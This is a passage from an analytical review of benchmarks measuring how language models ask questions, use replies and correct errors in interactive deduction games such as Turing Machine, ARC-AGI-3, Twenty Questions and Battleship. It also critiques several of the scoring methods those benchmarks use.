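People probably took more turns than models over similar games of Turing Machine, and they won more of them. Lost games might also explain part of the difference in turns, since hard games made up a third of the average person's wins in the standard mode but only a quarter of o4-mini-high's. But even if a hard game took twice as many turns as the others, this would explain only about one of the four extra turns that people took.

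The results in the harder mode support the same conclusion. People needed 38 turns per win instead of 20, and their success rate hardly fell. DeepSeek R1 took 12 turns per win instead of 13, but its success rate fell from 63.0% to 6.7%. Its low turn count is clearly not a sign of skill, though its three wins in the harder mode are little evidence of how it played in general.

Zhang and colleagues treat fewer turns as a sign of better reasoning, but a model can win many more games without using fewer turns. The two measures did improve together for GPT-4.1. When it had to choose without writing out its reasoning, it won 5.2% of the standard games and averaged 41 turns per win. With written reasoning, it won 63.0% and averaged 15 turns. The same change raised o4-mini-high's win rate from 57.8% to 81.5%, but its average stayed at 16 turns.

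Across the seven models that played the executable games, success and number of turns were almost unrelated (the correlation is about −0.1). In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a set of games about discovering a hidden rule, most models took between 8 and 11 turns per win, and reasoning models differed from other models much less in turns than in success rate.

The turn limit matters too. Gemini 3 Flash solved eight situation puzzles when it had five rounds and 14 when it had 20. Its solutions in the 20-round games took 13.3 rounds on average, so at most six of them could have come within five rounds, fewer than the eight it solved under the shorter limit. It therefore probably proposed explanations sooner when it had fewer rounds. The five-round limit also meant that its average could not exceed 5, so it would have seemed to play faster even though it solved fewer puzzles.

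Averaging turns over all games, including losses, can also mislead, because a short game may be a quick loss. Badola and colleagues average this way, and some of their games end as soon as the model makes a mistake. In one such game, the model and a program take turns naming words from a list, each starting with the last letter of the previous word, and breaking a rule loses the game at once. GPT-4o's games lasted 5.1 turns on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro's lasted 9.

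Turn counts are more useful when two models win about equally often at every level of difficulty. For example, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 81.9% and 81.3% of the easiest executable games, and 67.1% and 67.9% of the hardest, but Gemini needed about half as many turns.

Gemini's average number of turns may still be biased, because it lost 316 games through formatting errors, and longer games give more opportunities for such errors. But even if it had won all of those games in 20 turns each, its average would have stayed below nine, assuming that the count covers all 2,370 tasks. So Gemini seems to have needed fewer turns than Claude.

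### What success divided by turns rewards

Dividing the success rate by the number of turns is meant to combine accuracy and speed in one score. On the executable games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scores slightly higher than Claude 4.5 (5.99 against 5.69) because it takes fewer turns, although it loses more than half its games and Claude loses about a quarter. Someone who needs to limit the number of questions might accept that trade, but not if they also need correct answers.

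Worse, the measure can give a higher score to a player who is no better at any game. In the example with easy and hard games, the player who wins everything gets 100 ÷ 10 = 10, while the player who loses all the hard games gets 50 ÷ 4 = 12.5.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose a player has won w out of n games and used S turns in the games they won. The success rate is w/n and the average number of turns is S/w, so the measure is:

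(w/n) ÷ (S/w) = w² / (nS)

If the player wins one more of the n games, in t turns, this becomes (w + 1)² / (n(S + t)). The new value is higher only if

t < (S/w) × (2 + 1/w)

which, after many wins, is about twice the player's average so far. Winning a game that takes longer than that lowers the score, while losing it would have left the score unchanged. A player could therefore improve their result by giving up on every long game.

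Researchers can report speed more clearly by giving the success rate at several turn limits, as Yue and colleagues do for the situation puzzles. They can also compare two players only on the games that both won. A third option, used in the newest large test of interactive play, is to score each lost game as zero and adjust the score of each win for its length.

### Newer models

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, made up of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, takes one action per turn, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. As in a deduction game, an action can serve as a query, and the player has to form and revise ideas about hidden rules. But these are not deduction games in the narrow sense, because the player has no list of candidates and submits no final answer.

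For each level that a model finishes, the foundation divides a human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1% for that level. An unfinished level scores zero, so finishing slowly adds little to the score but never lowers it. Later levels count for more.

However, a model can win many levels and still score low. If it finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the human standard, it scores only 25%. That standard is also fairly demanding, because it is roughly the median for people who finished the level and ignores those who did not.

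When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40% and GPT-5.4 0.20%. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a typical human. A model that finished every level just before that limit would score up to about 4%, so these models must have left most levels unfinished.

The scores then rose quickly. In ARC Prize's published results, GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Some current models still score low. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%.

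Part of the increase comes from a change in the software that connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between turns. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 also needed this setup to score 100%.

The July score for GPT-5.6 came from the setup with notes only, so TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares it with 62.7% instead of 99.9%. That is still an eightfold increase in about two months. The older model's official score was also lower than it could achieve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled its score.

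GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. R&D World reports that this figure covers the levels Astra completed in a run with preserved reasoning, and that Astra took 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. Like the TurnBench averages, this one covers only wins, but it is much more reliable because the run scored 98.6% overall, so the average can exclude very few levels.

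These results show that people are not generally better than the best models at discovering hidden rules through interaction, and don't generally need fewer turns. The older scores are also a poor guide to current models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which won 49.2% and 74.2% of the executable games, scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, where their successors' scores are now nearly perfect.

The newest models would probably do much better on TurnBench and the executable games too, but GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 appear to have no published scores on these or on the situation puzzles. The 17.8% result in Turing Machine's harder mode is for one model from 2025.

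Success on ARC-AGI-3 does not carry over to every interactive task, however. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.37% on the benchmark's video games in September 2026, but most of its first plans were unworkable in the planning tasks by Tang and colleagues, where it had to request the facts. In the games, the result of every action appears on the screen, and a mistaken action often only adds some turns. Before its first plan in the planning tasks, a model receives only the facts it requests.

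## Do models ask the questions that narrow the answer fastest?

The best models choose their questions well in some games, and in one of them GPT-5 asked more informative questions than people did. Many other models wasted a lot of their questions, and models generally became less effective late in a game, when the remaining candidates were hard to tell apart. Researchers score the questions themselves because wins and losses don't show how well a model chose them.

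### How to score a question

If researchers can list the candidates, they can calculate a question's expected information gain, as in the Mastermind example. Later questions have less uncertainty left to remove, so Huang and colleagues divide the gain by the entropy remaining before the question. Splitting four equally likely candidates into two pairs gains 1 of the 2 remaining bits, so it scores 0.5. Separating the last two candidates also gains 1 bit, but scores 1 because it removes all the remaining uncertainty.

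They checked this score against human judgement at 200 points in games of Twenty Questions. An annotator saw the candidates, the game so far and two possible next questions, and picked the one they thought would narrow the candidates more. The annotator picked the higher-scoring question 76.5% of the time, and 86.5% of the time when most confident.

In other puzzles, the player asks for specific missing facts, and researchers can work out in advance which ones matter. They then judge a question by whether it asks for a fact in the minimal sufficient set, which is the smallest set of unknown facts that determines the answer whatever their values are.

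Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four animals that can swim. The player may ask whether the animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers:

| Animal | Gills | Lays eggs | Feathers | Replies that settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shark | yes | depends on the species | no | gills |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes | feathers |
| Dolphin | no | no | no | gills and eggs |
| Turtle | no | yes | no | all three |

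No two of these facts are enough to identify every animal, so the minimal sufficient set contains three. Some animals need fewer, and the question about gills alone identifies the shark. Huang and colleagues say that the penguin needs all three questions, but by their own definition its feathers are enough, because no other animal on the list has any. Only the turtle needs all three, because its lack of gills rules out the shark, its eggs rule out the dolphin, and its lack of feathers rules out the penguin.

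The set can also be larger than the number of questions a good player needs. If the player may also ask whether the animal is warm-blooded, a "yes" leaves the dolphin and the penguin, which the question about feathers separates. A "no" leaves the shark and the turtle, which the question about gills separates. No two facts chosen in advance would always be enough, but two questions are, because the player chooses the second after hearing the first reply.

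Neither score depends on how the player will use the information. In their planning tasks, Tang and colleagues use an optimisation program to calculate whether a question was worth asking, so a missing fact counts only if the decision depends on it.

### How much is missing, and what?

Huang and colleagues built a test suite called MT-InfoSeek, with 5,251 problems. A problem with several possible answers yields several tasks, so there are 9,006 tasks in all. The suite includes the logic problems about Alice, as well as problems that use school mathematics, networks of genes that switch one another on and off, diagnostic pathways from medical textbooks and guidelines, and Twenty Questions.

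A model can't do well by always guessing the likeliest answer, because the suite includes a task for each answer that fits the starting facts. In the logic and gene problems, the program that replies also reveals as little as possible while staying consistent with the hidden answer, so a model can't succeed through lucky replies.

Before letting the models play, the researchers gave them two tests on the logic problems. In the first, a model had to say how many more facts it needed. The models almost always recognised that something was missing, judging only 0.6% of the problems complete on average. But when two or more facts were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time. With two missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

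In the second test, a model had to name the facts it needed, up to four. No model named exactly the right set in more than 40% of the problems with two facts missing, or in more than 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts to choose improved these scores only a little. Miscounting is therefore a small part of the problem, and the models mostly fail to identify which facts matter.

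The exact-set score is strict, because one unnecessary fact counts against a model as much as a missing one. But the overlap between the chosen set and the right one was also low, even when the model knew how many facts to pick.

### One question at a time

The models do much better when they play than these results suggest. Even with three facts missing, gpt-oss-20B collected enough information in about four-fifths of its games. Playing is more forgiving because a model can waste several of its ten turns and can use each reply to choose its next question.

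Huang and colleagues tested the value of those replies by varying how many questions a model could ask per turn. On the logic and gene problems, models often collected more of the necessary information by spreading their questions over several turns than by asking the same number at once. We would expect this from the warm-blooded example. On the school mathematics problems, however, limiting models to one question per turn often hurt. Models that underestimated how much information was missing stopped too early and guessed.

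A poor first question usually does little damage if the second is a good one. The researchers compared games in which the first question asked for a fact in the minimal sufficient set with games in which the first question did not but the second did. The share of games in which the model went on to collect enough information differed by at most five percentage points for 12 of the 14 models, and by at most ten for all of them. The comparison leaves out games in which neither of the first two questions asked for a fact in the set, so it doesn't show that models always recover from a poor first question.

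A model that first asked about something outside the right set of facts was more likely to recover if its written reasoning on that turn had mentioned facts from the set. Merely noting that information was missing made almost no difference.

Later questions matter more as the number of missing facts grows. With one fact missing, models that asked more useful questions in the first three turns also collected enough information more often (a correlation of 0.60). With three missing, there was almost no correlation (−0.05). The correlation between collecting enough information and the usefulness of questions from the fourth turn onwards stayed between 0.46 and 0.48, while its correlation with the number of turns rose from 0.19 to 0.66.

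These figures are only a rough guide because they compare about 14 models, and a correlation of 0.47 among so few could be chance. The link with the number of turns is also partly automatic, since a model that asks one question per turn can't collect three facts in two turns. Still, it makes sense that a good start matters less when more remains to be found.

### Does written reasoning lead to better questions?

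Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, compared models with and without written reasoning in January 2026. The game was to identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities through yes-or-no questions, within 30 turns. In one version, the model saw the list of cities that were still possible. In the other, it saw only the conversation. A second model answered the questions, and a third crossed off the cities that each reply ruled out. Each model played 120 games per version:

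| Model | Written reasoning | List shown: won / turns / bits per turn | List hidden: won / turns / bits per turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 100% / 9.3 / 0.64 | 81% / 18.7 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 77% / 16.0 / 0.42 | 8% / 29.6 / 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 100% / 8.9 / 0.65 | 94% / 15.8 / 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B | no | 100% / 8.0 / 0.70 | 10% / 29.1 / 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B | yes | 100% / 7.1 / 0.78 | 93% / 14.9 / 0.42 |

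Both Qwen models seem to do far better with written reasoning when the list is hidden, though much of the improvement has little to do with their questions. Identifying one of 40 cities takes log₂ 40, or 5.32, bits of information. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B gained 4.95 bits per game on average, so its questions had ruled out nearly every other city on the researchers' list. However, it named the right city in only 8% of games.

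The average of 0.17 bits per turn is probably low because the model didn't have the list of cities. If it had established the city's country, only one city on the list might fit, but the model would still have dozens to choose from. It kept asking until the turns ran out, which spread the 4.95 bits over nearly 30 turns.

The version with the list shown is a better test of the questions themselves. In that version, written reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's information gain from 0.42 to 0.65 bits per turn. The two versions of Qwen3-30B are separately trained models, and the one that reasons gained 0.78 bits per turn, compared with 0.70 for the other. If questions could split the cities in any possible way, perfect play would average about 5.8 turns, including the turn that names the city. Qwen3-30B's 7.1 turns are fairly close to that.

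Written reasoning isn't essential, though. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't use it and still won 81% of its games with the list hidden. All of these models are small by the standards of 2026.

Pedrozo and colleagues also looked at the questions that a model considered in its reasoning but didn't ask. When shown the list, Qwen3-30B considered about six questions per turn and asked the most informative one only 26% of the time. Qwen3-8B considered about five and asked the most informative one 36% of the time.

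The measure behind this result is unfair to the models and can make sensible questions look like poor judgement. The best question that Qwen3-30B considered was scored at 1.40 bits on average, but a yes-or-no question can have an expected gain of at most 1 bit. The researchers must therefore have calculated the gain from the true reply, which the model could not know. By that measure, "Is it Tokyo?" scores highly whenever the city is Tokyo, and a model that sensibly asks about Asia instead appears to have made a mistake.

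### People and models at Battleship

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. Four ships lie hidden on a grid of 64 squares. One player, the captain, has 40 shots to sink them and may ask up to 15 questions. A partner who can see the whole board answers yes or no. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. Each model played 54 games as captain on the same boards, with GPT-5 as the partner.

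Partners sometimes make mistakes, and a reply that may be wrong carries less information. If p is the chance that the true answer is "yes" and ε is the chance that the partner gets it wrong, the expected information gain is:

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

Here H(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. The first term is the uncertainty about what the partner will reply, and the second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from the partner's mistakes. Grand and colleagues set ε at 0.1, so the best question, which has an even chance of a "yes", gains 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits instead of the 1 bit it would gain if the partner made no mistakes.

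| Captain | Bits per question | Questions that could reveal nothing | Questions per game | Targeting score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.716 |
| People | 0.351 | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.615 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 14.1 | 0.450 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.367 |

On average, GPT-5's questions gained 89% of the maximum possible information, and people's gained 66%. These averages correspond to questions with about a one-in-three chance of a "yes" for GPT-5 and about a one-in-five chance for people. People's median question gained 0.411 bits, which is more than their average, so some very weak questions pulled the average down. For example, one person asked whether there was a ship in the bottom left corner, which gained only 0.12 bits.

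The two weaker models asked many questions whose answers they could already have worked out. Multiplying the averages suggests that Llama-4-Scout gained about 3.6 bits of information per game from 15 questions, while GPT-5 gained about 3.8 bits from eight.

People and GPT-5 asked several questions early but saved some for later. Llama-4-Scout tended to use all 15 questions before it had learned much from its shots, so it had none left to follow up on what the shots revealed.

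The targeting score combines the share of the ships' squares that the captain hits with the share of shots that hit a ship. It is a poor measure of question-asking, because a simple program that asks no questions and always shoots at the square most likely to contain a ship scores 0.614, almost the same as people.

Better questions also help little if the player can't use the replies. The researchers had Llama-4-Scout propose several questions and calculated which would gain the most information. This raised its average information gain to 0.469 bits, level with GPT-5, but its targeting score rose only from 0.367 to 0.393. Huang and colleagues likewise found that models whose questions were equally informative could differ widely in how often they named the right answer.

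A win rate can also hide slow play, because a Wordle player has six guesses and can waste one or two and still win. *Winning Isn't Reasoning* (Scroggins, Yamoah and Dorley, May 2026) compared language models with two programs that calculate every guess, using more than 5,400 games of Wordle, with 100 for each set-up. One program uses the value of information, meaning how much the reply is likely to improve later choices. The other uses minimax regret, which limits how far a choice can fall short of the best one in the worst case. The language models could win about as often as the programs, but they reduced the uncertainty less reliably and usually took longer to narrow down the word.

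### Good starts and slow finishes

Models often make quick progress and then stall. Zhou and colleagues measured this in 2025 with AR-Bench, a set of three games with 25 rounds each. In the first, a detective game, the model questions one of five suspects each round to identify the murderer. The second uses situation puzzles like the one about the man with hiccups. In the third, the model must find a four-digit number with no repeated digits, and each guess gets the same kind of score as in Mastermind.

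GPT-4o found the number in only 35% of games, and Llama-3.1-70B in 8%. The limit on rounds was not the main problem, since giving Llama-3.1-70B 100 rounds instead of 25 raised its success rate only to 18%. The game has 5,040 possible numbers, about four times the number of codes in standard Mastermind, which Knuth's rule always solves within five guesses. Undergraduates did far better than GPT-4o across the three games.

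To track progress in the two story games, Zhou and colleagues wrote key questions covering each puzzle's solution. After every round, another model judged how many of these questions could be answered from the conversation so far. After 25 rounds, 51.2% of the key questions in the detective cases and 44.0% in the situation puzzles could be answered from GPT-4o's conversations. In the number game, the researchers measured progress by counting correct digits instead.

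Across all the models, progress scores rose by an average of 7.7% between rounds 5 and 10, but only 2.5% between rounds 20 and 25. When Llama-3.1-70B had 100 rounds, its score rose by 45.8% in the first 50 and 6.7% in the last 50. Some slowing is natural because a player finds the easy clues first, but these models slowed down with about half of the story still unknown.

Models stall partly because of the questions they ask. In the detective cases, they often asked suspects vague questions, such as "Did you notice anything unusual?" An innocent suspect and a guilty one could give the same answer, so the question does little to tell them apart. In the games that went well, the models asked about something specific, such as whether the suspect had touched the murder weapon.

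GPT-4o also asked about the wrong part of the day. This happened in 31% of the detective cases it got wrong.

Repetition is another common fault. In one situation puzzle, a man watches the execution of someone who looks exactly like him. The model asked whether the man had meant his twin brother to take the blame, and then whether he had framed his twin brother. The second question could add almost nothing to the first. In other puzzles, models asked about facts already given in the story. In the number game, they kept guessing numbers that contained digits they should have ruled out. In 55% of the number games that GPT-4o lost, it found a correct digit but never worked out the digit's position.

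Zhang, Lu and Jaitly (2024) had noticed similar habits in older models. Their paper, *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games*, includes several attempts to guess the word "printer". In one, the small model Vicuna-7B learned that the answer was an object, then asked whether it was a material object, a solid object and an inanimate object. In another, it asked about possible uses one at a time, from transport to cooking to cleaning, and each "no" excluded only a small group of things. GPT-4 began with broader questions, such as whether the object was man-made and whether it was electronic. It guessed the word in 15 questions, even though the answering model had wrongly said that the object fits in one hand.

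More recent models stall too, though the best do so later. In the Twenty Questions part of MT-InfoSeek, Huang and colleagues tracked how much uncertainty remained after each reply. One of the two sets of games has 405 candidates, so nine questions that each halve the remaining candidates are enough to identify the answer. Nearly all the models reduced the uncertainty quickly at first, but it often levelled off in later turns, and more of it remained for weaker models.

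By that stage, broad categories no longer help because the remaining candidates have most things in common. The models' later questions also tended to have no clear yes-or-no answer for many of these candidates. The measurements may exaggerate the stall somewhat because, as in the city game, the model doesn't see the researchers' list. A question that separates two things the model treats as possible answers scores nothing if neither is on the list.

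Repeating a question can be useful when the answers are noisy, because each repeat provides new information. But the player has to divide a limited budget between new candidates and promising old ones. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested five models on this choice in October 2026, using a simulated series of laboratory measurements. Three models spent most of the budget re-testing candidates, while another re-tested too little. The three seem to have run out of new candidates worth trying. When the researchers gave them a list of untried candidates, they re-tested less, and two of them made much better final choices on real protein data.

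## Do models draw the right conclusions from the replies, and correct their mistakes?

Models often draw the wrong conclusions, even when the replies are enough to determine the answer. Given the same questions and replies, some models find the answer and others don't. Models also tend not to correct their own wrong conclusions, and their scores fall when the game corrects one of its earlier replies. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 and early 2026.

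### What a correct update looks like

After a reliable reply, a player should cross off every candidate the reply contradicts and keep the rest. Keeping a candidate that should go wastes a turn or two. Crossing off the true answer is much worse, because the player can't then reach it by elimination without putting it back on the list.

Suppose the code in the 16-code Mastermind game is 23, and the codebreaker opens with 12. One colour is right but in the wrong place, which leaves 31, 41, 23 and 24 as possible codes. The codebreaker wrongly assumes the misplaced colour is the 1, crosses off 23 and 24, and guesses 31. Again, one colour is right but in the wrong place. Neither of the two codes they kept fits this score. If the code were 31, the guess would have won, and if it were 41, the guess would have had a colour in the right place.

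A careful player would realise their mistake, go back to the two scores and find 23. But anyone who still believes that the code has no 2 can never win, because every code without a 2 contradicts one of the scores.

Later replies don't always reveal the mistake. If the code is 24 and the codebreaker guesses 33 after making the same mistake, the score is "nothing right". That leaves only 41 on the shortened list, so the codebreaker is certain of a wrong answer.

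If replies may be wrong, the player has to use Bayes' rule instead of a list. Take the game from Fan and colleagues in which the program hides a number from 1 to 4, and suppose that each reply has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The player multiplies each number's probability by 0.9 if the reply fits it and by 0.1 if it doesn't, then rescales:

| Number | At the start | After "yes, it is odd" | After "yes, it is above 2" |
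| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 25% | 45% | 81% |
| 4 | 25% | 5% | 9% |

If the player now asks again whether the number is odd and hears "no", 3 and 4 become equally likely, at 45% each. A player who crossed off the even numbers after the first reply can't recover this way, because a probability of zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) compared models with this kind of calculation. The models had to infer an unknown quantity from evidence that arrived turn by turn and, in some tasks, use it to forecast outcomes. Among seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones used the evidence better, but their updates matched the exact result only occasionally.

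Some replies are correct but vague. In the Twenty Questions games that Huang and colleagues ran, the answering model could say "pass" if neither yes nor no was right. Two of the three answering models they compared said "pass" when asked whether Mount Rushmore, a mountain with carved faces, is man-made. That reply is useful because it makes ordinary mountains and ordinary tools less likely. Several of the stronger models stayed accurate despite asking many questions that drew a "pass". In one game, the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking kept asking about the object's material and origin after repeated passes, and ended with a wrong answer.

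### The same record, different answers

In trace transfer, researchers give one model's finished record of questions and replies to other models and ask each for the answer. This tests how well models use replies, separately from how well they choose questions. When Huang and colleagues did this with Twenty Questions, the stronger models named the hidden thing more reliably from the same record.

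Two models can ask equally informative questions and still differ widely in how often they reach the right answer. In one set of 111 games about animals, places and food, questions from Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-4B-Thinking were each expected to remove about 17% of the remaining uncertainty on average, but Gemini named the right answer in 46% of the games and Qwen in 21%. Each model chose its own questions, so this comparison is less controlled than trace transfer. In another game, Qwen learned that the answer was a bear-like animal, then went back to candidates that did not fit and guessed wrong.

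Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test with their detective cases, situation puzzles and number games. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-405B produced the records, and several models answered from them. The results varied most in the situation puzzles, by 18.5% on average. Larger models did better in the situation puzzles and number games.

These tests show that good questions are not enough, but using the replies takes knowledge as well as reasoning. A model that knows more animals has an advantage in Twenty Questions, even if it reasons no better. The records were also often incomplete, so a model could do better by guessing well. In the situation puzzles, the score measures how closely the model's explanation matches the official one, character by character, so wording may account for some of the difference.

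Asking and updating may still be related skills, since models that asked more informative questions also tended to name the right answer more often. Reading a finished record also requires only one conclusion, while a model playing the game has to update after every reply.

Incomplete records are not an issue with the school mathematics problems, because Huang and colleagues could check whether the collected facts determined the answer. With four facts missing, gpt-oss-120B at medium effort collected enough information in 60.1% of the problems but answered only 31.8% correctly. It therefore failed on at least 47% of the problems for which it had enough information. GPT-5-mini had almost no such losses, collecting enough information in 99.8% of the problems and answering 99.7% correctly. The gap also depends on the task. On a second set of problems, which the researchers had designed to be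 harder, gpt-oss-120B collected enough information in 88.2% and answered 81.3% correctly.

Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o misread the scores in 61% of the number games it lost, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 78% of its losses. GPT-4o overlooked evidence in 44% of the situation puzzles it failed and added unsupported details to its explanation in 72%.

### Wrong conclusions that persist

A wrong conclusion does little harm if the model notices it in time. Zhang and colleagues tracked this in the standard mode of their Turing Machine games, where each verifier tests a code against one hidden rule. The models wrote out their reasoning as they played, and Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted each conclusion they stated about a verifier's rule and compared it with the true rule. A conclusion counted as wrong if it excluded the true rule, but not if it included other possible rules as well.

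The researchers then followed each model's first wrong conclusion about a verifier to the end of the game:

| Model | First wrong conclusions | Persisted | Model never returned to the verifier | Games won with a persistent error | Games won without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini-high | 66 | 53% | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 142 | 63% | 46% | 8% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 141 | 87% | 55% | 13% | 85% |
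| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 92% | 72% | 13% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 144 | 93% | 86% | 8% | 91% |

The last column includes games in which the model made no such error and games in which it corrected one.

The models never revisited most of their persistent errors in writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated no further conclusion about the verifier in 69 of its 96 cases, and its next conclusion was wrong again in 19 of the other 27. DeepSeek R1 returned to only 20 of its 144 wrong conclusions, but it was no longer wrong in half of those 20. So it may be better at correcting errors than its 93% rate of uncorrected errors suggests, if something prompts it to look again. When o4-mini-high returned to a verifier, it was no longer wrong in 25 of 43 cases.

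The method probably overstates how often errors persist. A manual check of 120 outputs found that the extraction step had missed 13.7% of the conclusions. When it misses a correction, the model appears never to have revisited that verifier. The reasoning models may also have corrected some errors in their private reasoning without mentioning it.

Zhang and colleagues also report that models become less likely to correct their errors in later rounds. When a model drew a wrong conclusion and stated a conclusion again in the next round, the new one was also wrong about 65–70% of the time. By the fifth round, a model that was still wrong was almost certain to be wrong again. They take this as evidence that models get stuck, but we would expect some of the rise anyway, because models correct the easy errors in the first few rounds and the errors that remain by the fifth are mostly hard ones.

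The difference in win rates is large, but it doesn't show how many losses the persistent errors caused. Hard games have more complicated rules, so a model is more likely both to misjudge a verifier and to lose for other reasons. A model that submits its answer too soon also loses the chance to revisit a verifier, so the early answer helps cause both the persistent error and the loss. To measure the effect of the error, researchers would have to compare games that were the same except for one planted mistake.

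Still, different models seem to lose for different reasons. Going by the rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a persistent error in 55 games and lost 48 of them, which is most of its 58 losses. By contrast, o4-mini-high had a persistent error in only 19 of its 49 losses, so it must have lost most of the others for some other reason. It also won nine games despite a persistent error. This can happen if the wrong rule still allows the right code, or if the model corrects itself without writing the correction down.

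Newer models can drop wrong ideas in some settings. GPT-6 Astra and its successors finish nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules they have to discover. But that benchmark scores only actions, so its results don't show how often these models draw a wrong conclusion or how quickly they correct it.

### When the game corrects a reply

Fan and colleagues came closer to the experiment that TurnBench lacks. In their executable games, the program gave a false reply to the model's second question, then told the model on the next turn that the reply was false. The model then had to drop whatever it had concluded from that reply and keep everything else.

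The researchers had also tried two milder changes. One was to add meaningless text, as described earlier, and the other was to leave the full record of a previous game in the conversation. The table gives the share of games won in each case:

| Model | Normal game | Previous game left in | Meaningless text added | One reply corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 77.5% | 70.3% | 57.6% |
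| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 49.7% | 42.8% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5% | 45.8% | 44.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 44.4% | 40.3% | 36.0% |

The correction hurts every model more than either of the other changes does. The longer conversation can't explain this, because leaving in a whole previous game did no harm. The model may waste its third question, which it chooses while it still believes the false reply, but models rarely ran out of turns in the normal games.

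However, a model can lose before it receives the correction. Suppose the hidden number is 3. The model asks whether the number is odd and gets a "yes", then asks whether it is above 2 and gets a false "no". Only 1 fits both replies, so a good player submits 1 and loses. In the published procedure, the correction seems to arrive only if the model asks a third question.

This flaw would hurt fast players most, and the faster models did have larger drops. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which needed the fewest turns per win in the normal games, lost 16.7 percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 12.5, Qwen3-max 7.7, and DeepSeek-3.2, the slowest, 5.3. Four models are too few to prove that the flaw caused this pattern, and models that win more games can also drop further. But the published results don't include how many games ended before the correction, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with revising beliefs.

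A player who keeps only a list of the remaining candidates can't easily use a correction, because the list doesn't show which reply removed which candidate. The player has to work through the replies again. The models could have done this, because the whole conversation was in their context.

Another test by Fan and colleagues suggests that models are poor at judging which replies their answers depend on. In the comparison where models received every reply at once, the researchers asked each model which replies it could do without, then removed those replies and asked for the answer again. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 83% of the replies as unnecessary, and its success rate fell from 70.8% to 48.9% without them. DeepSeek-3.2 marked 65%, and its success rate fell from 42.5% to 18.2%.

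The task is harder than it sounds because a reply may be unnecessary only if certain others are kept. In the number game, either "it equals 3" or the combination of "odd" and "above 2" is enough to identify the number. A model that discards all three replies can no longer identify it.

### Winning with a wrong belief

All of these tests measure a model's beliefs indirectly, through its answers or written reasoning. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, asked models directly what they believed. He tested them on Regent Chess, his own version of chess, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. The king starts as the royal piece, but either player can secretly transfer that status to another piece from their fourth turn, and again after 15 more moves.

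On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. The software recorded the secret transfers, and Joshi used this record after the game to check whether the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that things a model considers 70% likely are true about 70% of the time.

Sometimes a model captured a piece that it had said was more than 50% likely to be the royal one. If its beliefs were well calibrated, it would be right in more than half of these captures:

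| Model | Right / high-confidence captures | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 / 62 | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 / 14 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 / 24 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, higher output limit | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 / 8 | 50% |

The result for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is clear and held in two separate batches of games (0 of 22 and 1 of 40). The other models' samples are much smaller. With only eight captures, Gemini 3.1 Pro's true rate could be from about 21% to 79%, so it may have been well calibrated.

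The models could hardly have located the royal piece, because the opponent was a fixed program that moved royal status at nearly random times. Once such moves were possible, none of the predictors Joshi tried, including one with access to the game's internal state, reliably beat giving every piece the same probability. So Flash-Lite's mistake was claiming to know where the piece was. Its beliefs were worse than equal probabilities even on turns without a capture.

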